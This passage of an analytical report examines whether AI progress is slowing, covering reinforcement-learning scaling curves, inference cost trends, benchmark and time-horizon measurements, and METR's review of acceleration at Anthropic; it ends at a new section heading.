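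This is one reason to expect diminishing returns. When a model solves a problem half the time, almost every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. When it succeeds 99% of the time, about 85% of groups contain only successes. As the model improves, it therefore learns less from the same set of problems, unless the developer adds harder ones.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring the curve. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems, tested them on similar problems that they had held back, and fitted an S-curve:

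pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
- C_mid is the compute that brings half of the total possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

When B is 1, a tenth of C_mid brings 9% of the possible gain, C_mid 50%, ten times C_mid 91%, and a hundred times C_mid 99%. The first two of these tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, and the third adds only 8.

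If B is above 1, returns per unit of compute increase at first. Khatri and colleagues fitted a B of about 2 to their best recipe in one comparison. At that value, the first half of C_mid brings 20% of the gain, and the second half brings another 30%. This is the closest any result here comes to avoiding diminishing returns, but the increase is brief, and the evidence for it is thin because they excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from the fit.

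A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the next 50,000. But the curve's ceiling was specific to the model and training recipe, and changes to either could raise it. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A run that levels off is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training in general has leveled off.

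A ceiling is also hard to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The two fits were often almost identical. When the researchers extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed in programming problems flattened as the S-curve predicted.

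Companies tend to publish the part of the training curve that is straight on a logarithmic scale. Meta reported "log-linear growth" for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, with gains that carried over to tasks outside the training set, and Microsoft AI (2026) described training designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". These are good results for a developer, but log-linear growth still means diminishing returns per unit of training, and performance could still level off with further training.

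### Reasoning training needs good pre-training

According to a popular account of the past two years, reasoning training took over from pre-training after pre-training stopped producing large gains. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how the two stages interact, using chess because they could check every move. They pre-trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles.

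Models with longer pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, because further pre-training brought smaller and smaller gains. Shen and colleagues also found a link between longer pre-training and faster later improvement in a 1-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, but the pattern makes it risky to credit a reasoning model's gains to one stage of training alone.

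A sceptic can still argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. One test is to give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each solves at least once. If the original model solves just as many given 1,024 attempts, reasoning training has mainly made it more reliable. Cheng and colleagues often found that the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Shen and colleagues also found that training on hard chess puzzles could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent before. The claim that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities therefore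 fails on some tasks, although greater reliability accounts for a lot of the improvement.

### Ord's case that the cheap gains are over

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argues that reasoning training scales badly and has been useful mainly because it lets models make use of much longer answers. In the o1 charts he starts from, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, and because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Ord therefore estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

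He then compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain at first, because it made up so little of the total cost. In Ord's illustration, o1's reasoning training cost 1% as much as its pre-training:

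| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2x |

Each row brings the same gain in capability on Ord's straight line, but the cost of that gain rises from 9% of the training bill to several times the full bill. Ord thought xAI had already reached the 100% row with Grok 4 and that other companies were not far behind. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had similarly predicted earlier in 2025 that reasoning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months, and that its growth would slow to about 4x a year once it caught up with total training compute.

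After that, Ord sees inference as the main remaining way to improve performance with more compute. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but every user has to pay for longer thinking every time. If a model needs 30 times as much inference compute to reach its headline score, using it at that level costs 30 times as much, however many customers there are.

The direction of Ord's argument is better supported than its numbers, because small errors in the slope produce large errors in the compute multiplier. His own readings of the o1 chart give 16.5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute rather than 10,000. The o3 chart he uses as a check, which rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range, implies about 7,400. He also assumes that pre-training had stalled, which Vinyals disputed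 a month later when Google released Gemini 3.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning models gain a lot from longer answers and that harder tasks often need them. It disputes how poor the returns to reinforcement learning are and how long users will have to pay for longer answers.

On returns, it points out that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If Ord's slope for reinforcement learning doubled, it would match the slope for inference, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times the compute instead of 1,000,000. With compute growing 5x a year, that step would take about four years instead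 of nearly nine. But those experiments were much smaller than the training runs for o1 or o3, and Khatri and colleagues also found ceilings on performance, which Ord's straight line leaves out.

Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million in December. Because each of the newer model's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At the fast end of Epoch's range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first becomes able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

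Ord and Epoch are mostly talking about different customers. Falling prices help customers who are content with last year's capability, but not those who always want the newest and pay the frontier price each year. Epoch also admits that prices could start to fall more slowly, because very small models may never handle long tasks well and benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of models trained to imitate larger ones.

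Higher spending on inference doesn't always mean worse returns, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more compute partly because they take on larger tasks. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than answering a question about one, just as it takes a person more hours. It is therefore more useful to compare a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same job. On this basis, Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in inference.

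### The same puzzles for $34,000 and for 52 cents

Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, show both sides of this argument. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times the compute.

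If the smaller run counts as one unit of compute, the first unit produced 75.7 points and the next 171 added 11.8 in total, an average of 0.07 points each. The larger run nearly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but returns still diminished very steeply.

The foundation first estimated that the smaller run cost around $20 a puzzle. It later raised that to about $200, using the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, because the preview never went on sale. By the same pricing, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle. Both figures are estimates of what a customer might have paid, not what OpenAI spent.

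In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same benchmark for $0.52 a puzzle. The smaller o3 run cost nearly 400 times as much per puzzle and the larger one about 66,000 times as much, and both scored lower. Extending the o3 curve would have suggested that a score of 98% would be extremely expensive. That curve may have been accurate for o3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different relationship between cost and score.

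The fall is too large to be typical, though. ARC-AGI-1 was a famous target by then, and developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles. The revised o3 cost also depends on another model's price, so the true ratio could easily be several times larger or smaller. The main point would hold even if the ratio were ten times smaller.

### Is a completed task getting cheaper?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found across a much wider set of benchmarks that the price of achieving a given score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Over the same period, the price of running the frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

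These trends can hold at the same time. Suppose a benchmark run on the best model costs $10 today, frontier prices triple each year, and the price of a fixed score falls to a fifth of its level each year. In two years, a customer who always buys the best model would pay $90 per run, while one who needs only today's quality would pay 40 cents.

Posted prices can also mislead because companies charge by the token. If the price per token halves but a model writes four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to correct for this by multiplying each model's posted price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and adjusting for quality. Its central estimate was that the price per task had risen since April 2025, but the margin of error ranged from a steep fall to more than a doubling.

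The study concludes that the question can't be answered from its data. Two thirds of the observations came from before July 2026 but relied on token counts from that summer, so the index couldn't detect changes in how many tokens a model used. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier, which are most likely to have driven prices down. Taken literally, its margin of error excludes a fivefold annual fall, but with so many of the cheapest models missing, this is weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' result. It does show that their result may not describe what an ordinary customer pays for a finished task.

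Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that demand from agents working on long tasks may soon exceed the supply of compute and raise the price of access to frontier models, while everyday users move to smaller models, though it predicts that those smaller models will quickly catch up with today's best.

### Many agents at once

Companies can also spend inference compute on running many copies of a model in parallel. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. But Naam argues that extra agents help finish many jobs quickly and do little to help a system solve harder problems. He finds that on hard problems, the gains from more agents often shrink extremely fast and may stop altogether.

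The size of the effect depends on the type of curve. If output grows in proportion to the number of agents, 10,000 agents do 10,000 times the work of one. If it grows as the square root of that number, they do 100 times as much, and if it grows as the 0.1 power, only 2.5 times as much. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, so each tenfold increase in team size may add less than the last. He notes that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues instead assumes that doubling research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is an increasing return.

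One of Naam's figures comes from real work at OpenAI, where the average researcher's token use grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each one ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase in experiments, the exponent is about 0.1. This measure is crude because researchers also use AI for work other than running experiments, and some of the experiments may have been better.

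OpenAI's 2024 results for o1 show the same diminishing returns on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. When a model's most common answer is wrong, asking it more often doesn't help. The same method raised the AIME score more, from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring program raised it to 93%.

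Returns can hold up much better when something can reliably recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of solving it, 1,000 have about 10%, and 10,000 have 63%. The return per attempt barely diminishes up to about 1,000 attempts. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, allowing 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50 raised the score of a version of o1 trained for programming from 213 to 362 points, which was above the gold medal threshold.

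This also suggests how a benchmark could exaggerate the fading. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 1 in 2 chance of solving any problem in the easier half of a test, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving any problem in the harder half. Ten attempts per problem bring the score to about 50%, and a hundred bring it to only 50.5%, which looks like a ceiling. Ten thousand bring it to about 82%. But if the model has no chance of solving the harder half, the ceiling is real. Naam doubts that parallel agents can supply the new ideas such problems need.

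The most striking evidence against Naam is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A single agent would need about a century to work that many hours. Naam replies that the number of agents measures how much OpenAI spent, not what the additional agents contributed. Measuring their contribution would require running the same model on the same problem with 100 agents, and then with 1,000.

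## Is measured progress slowing, steady or speeding up?

On the broadest public measures, progress sped up during 2024 and has been roughly steady since. Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the company's progress sped up again in late 2025, although people disagree about by how much and whether its pace is still rising. No major series shows a stall in what the best models can do. The closest to a stall is OpenAI's pre-training loss, which seems to have barely moved for almost three years while test scores kept rising.

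### The best models on the ECI

Epoch AI's ECI scores for four models, each the best of its time, give these rates:

| From | To | Gain | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | o1 (142.3) | 16.5 | 21 months | 9.5 |
| o1 (142.3) | GPT-5 (150) | 7.7 | 8 months | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 (150) | GPT-6 Astra (167) | 17 | 13 months | 16 |

The rate rises in every row, but this is weak evidence of continuing acceleration, because measurement error can distort rates over periods this short.

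A line fitted through many models is more reliable. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, close to the 165 or 166 expected at 14 to 15 points a year.

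Marcus argued in the same month, April 2024, that progress had slowed since GPT-4. He may have been right about the previous year, but on this index progress was faster over the next two and a half years.

### Which curve fits best?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another model to the data and repeated the test.

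On the first three measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch could also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

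Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The choice between them greatly affects forecasts, because a pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies runaway acceleration. The data up to April 2026 could not rule out either.

The three measures that sped up also overlap, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models heavily on tasks like these, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

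### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a different way to handle the problem that tests stop being useful as models improve. It times human experts on a large collection of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest tasks in the original collection were 66 one-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems that take an expert a full day.

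Understanding AI gives the series in round numbers: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. How fast that is depends on where the line starts. METR's January 2026 update gave three doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
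| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Later estimates are less extreme than the one in the last row. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both put the doubling time at about four months. The institute's estimate uses the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Four months is also consistent with the ECI, on which the best models gain about 15 points a year and 5 points roughly match one doubling.

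Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the tasks. For the January update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's on the old set, equivalent to a doubling every 6.2 months, and 61 times on the new set, equivalent to a doubling every 4.9 months.

In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical model, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it offsets only about a month of progress at the recent pace.

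### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is "at least 16 hours", and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take a person 16 hours and there are 20 of them. A model solves 90% of the 8-hour tasks and 16 of the 20 longest ones. It never falls to 50%, so the horizon has to come from extending the curve beyond the data. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 52 hours. If the model had solved 15 of the longest tasks instead of 16, the answer would have been 32 hours. (METR fits its curve to many more tasks, but at the long end it has the same problem.)

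The measured rate of progress also depends on the success rate chosen. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by more than 80%, from about 6.6 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose by only 27%, from 55 minutes to 70. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard for reliable work, and that the chart covers only software tasks. He also notes that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% or 95% success rate, which is a good reason to follow the 80% horizon while METR looks for longer tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that time horizons badly overstate the real work models can do.

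### Tests that last only a few months

Individual benchmarks give the most dramatic evidence of fast progress. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's best score tripled between two models released four weeks apart. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the set-up the ARC Prize Foundation uses for fair comparisons. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated.

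These results rule out a stall on those tests, but they don't show that progress is accelerating. Under the logistic curve that Epoch uses, scores on a test with the same slope as ARC-AGI rise from 5% to 97.6% over about 32 ECI points. At 15 points a year, that would take a little over two years, but Tier 4 took 14 months. Models may have improved faster at mathematics than on the index as a whole, or Tier 4 may have a steeper slope because many of its problems become solvable at about the same level of ability. One test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

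How long a test stays useful also depends on how hard its makers made it for current models. A test on which models already score 40% will stop being useful sooner than one on which they score 1%, even if progress is equally fast.

### OpenAI's pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity figures that track pre-training alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives them as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models.

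The fall was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as nearly flat from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and steep from GPT-5.3 onwards. If this reading is right, Sutskever's 2024 remark about a plateau in pre-training fairly described OpenAI, his former company. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the best ECI score rose by more than 25 points.

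The flat stretch doesn't show that returns to compute had collapsed, because most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The chart may also be unreliable, since it has few points, Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and changing how a model splits text into tokens can change its loss per token without improving its predictions.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

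Test scores can rise even when pre-training doesn't improve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, measured by perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from outside pre-training. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

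### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent speed-up comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they could see scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

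In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on them. It said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

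The main public result is that Anthropic's models' scores on its version of the ECI have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier put the old rate at about 15.5 points a year, so the new one would be about 29. METR, which also considered the redacted evidence, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

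Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, whose training ended between July and October. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and got about the same answer almost every time.

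### What METR thinks caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

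The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. The timing is better evidence, since the bend in October 2025 came roughly when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But other things at Anthropic also changed that autumn, and METR can't publish the evidence it used to separate their effects.

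METR's researchers had not expected this result. They write in a summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a clear acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. AI labour could be that input.

They also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. They say they are not confident in this finding, because their picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more information. Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is.

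The index could overstate or understate the pace of progress. It concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which may have improved faster than messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as models have begun to solve famous open problems.

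Anthropic's own statements have moved closer to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR also saw a private version and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The filing isn't independent confirmation, because a company selling shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, although crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to stricter security.

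### Was it a single large model?

Ord argues that much of the speed-up was a one-off jump. Like Todd, he points to the unusually large training run behind Mythos. After allowing for that run, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

The sizes are plausible. The old rate was 15.5 points a year, so the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times that rate is about 8 points over a year. Mythos scored about 8 points above a model released two months earlier, and two months of progress at the old rate would explain fewer than 3 of them. Ord's argument is also compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company's total training compute can grow smoothly even when the company puts an unusually large share of it into one run.

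His figure of 1.4 falls just outside METR's statistical interval, which assumes METR's way of drawing the line, but inside its broader range of 1.3 to 3. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. His reply is fair, but outsiders cannot check it.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their results keep rising steeply after the jump.

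### Was it a delayed copy of 2024?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist instead explains Anthropic's acceleration as a single, late speed-up from reasoning training, like OpenAI's in 2024. The unreleased models are consistent with this, since a one-off change of method can make a company's progress permanently faster. OpenAI's faster pace since 2024 has lasted two years. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration at Anthropic but can't explain why it has lasted. This objection is weaker against a new training method, because a company can keep scaling it up.

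Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9 times also roughly fits Epoch's finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Naam's comparison, cited in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly shows Claude going from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The industry's best score has shown no clear break from its trend since 2024. METR says that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

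But Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since February 2025, eight months before the bend. If the bend is a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up, most of the benefit of reasoning must have come later, perhaps because Anthropic had used little reinforcement learning at first. Anthropic's earlier rate, 15.5 points a year, was already about as fast as the industry's rate in the reasoning era. If points on the two indices are roughly comparable, Anthropic had already matched the 2024 speed-up, and its rise to 29 points a year is a further acceleration.

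Mowshowitz also doubts that catching up explains the apparent break in the trend. He expects Mythos to have the same weaknesses that made earlier Claude models score poorly on the ECI, so if Claude stops scoring poorly, he counts that as a real break. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right. Catching up can explain only as many points as Anthropic was behind.

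The delayed speed-up probably explains part of the bend in late 2025, which is consistent with METR's remarks about other causes. Whether it explains the pace in October 2026 depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### Why a year of data can't settle it

A hypothetical company's models gain 15 points a year, then 30 points in the following year. Three different histories could produce the 30-point gain. In the first, the rate stays at 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds another 15 points after six months. In the second, the rate doubles at the start of the year and stays there. In the third, the rate climbs steadily from 15 to 45 over the year and keeps climbing.

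| Months after the change | One-off jump | One-off rise in slope | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 23 | 15 | 11 |
| 9 | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

During the first year, the second and third histories never differ by more than 4 points, while Epoch's margin of error for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, spanned about 7. With only a handful of models in the year, a straight line and an upward curve fit about equally well. A year later, however, the two histories are 30 points apart. The three histories also have different rates of progress at month 12, at 15, 30 and 45 points a year.

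A total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it. An index of AI ability could speed up in the same way if tests of fast-improving skills, such as programming, came to make up more of it.

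A temporary boost can also look like acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning resembles Ord's argument about early gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute. METR's tasks became too short to measure the best models just as this prediction was due to be tested.

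### What these series leave open about returns

Measurements of progress over time can be used to test claims about a slowdown or a stall. Testing claims about diminishing returns or below-trend scaling also requires published compute figures.

The same models can show constant or steeply diminishing returns, depending on the measure. *METR Time Horizons* notes in its footnotes that effective compute was growing about 10x a year, the same rate as time horizons. The post says this is probably a coincidence, but taken at face value, it means the length of task a model can complete rises in proportion to effective compute, so returns don't diminish. On the ECI, the same progress is roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is steeply diminishing returns.

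METR's finding at Anthropic provides a little evidence about returns, because progress sped up while compute grew no faster than before. Each doubling of compute therefore came with about twice the earlier gain. Suppose Anthropic's compute grew fivefold a year, like the frontier's, and its gain rose from 15 points in one year to 30 in the next. If it started with 1 unit of compute, it added 4 units in the first year and 20 in the second. The gain per added unit fell from 3.75 points to 1.5, so returns per unit diminished by 60% even though annual progress doubled.

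## Why do some users and firms see a plateau?

A new model can score higher on every test and still make no difference to a particular person or company. The person may only ask for things that older models already did well. The company may have to wait for its own staff to check and release what the model produces. Or the model may do well on tidy test problems but badly on people's messier real work. Evidence supports each of these explanations, and all of them can be true while models are still improving.

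### Tasks that older models already did well

More compute makes a model more capable, but more capability doesn't always make it more useful. If u is usefulness to a given person, k is capability and C is compute, then

du/dC = du/dk × dk/dC

Scaling laws and benchmarks concern the capability gained from a little more compute (dk/dC). If a model already does someone's tasks well, more capability makes it barely more useful to that person (du/dk is close to zero). More compute then adds little usefulness either (du/dC), even if it adds a lot of capability. That person sees diminishing returns to capability rather than to compute.

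Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 98% to 99% on easy requests and from 20% to 60% on hard ones. Someone who makes 95 easy requests and 5 hard ones a month gets 97 good answers instead of 94. A researcher who makes 50 of each gets about 80 instead of 59.

Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress*, written the day OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, reported that AI had become only slightly better at everyday tasks, while o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath's problems, compared with about 2% for the best earlier model. It said that people who didn't work in mathematics, science or programming mostly couldn't see the difference. Almost a year later, OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Neither piece measured user satisfaction, so they are only weak evidence that everyday users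 had all they needed.

Some everyday users see no improvement because their questions already get good answers, while others want help with work that models still do poorly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), for example, noted that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

### More code, but not many more releases

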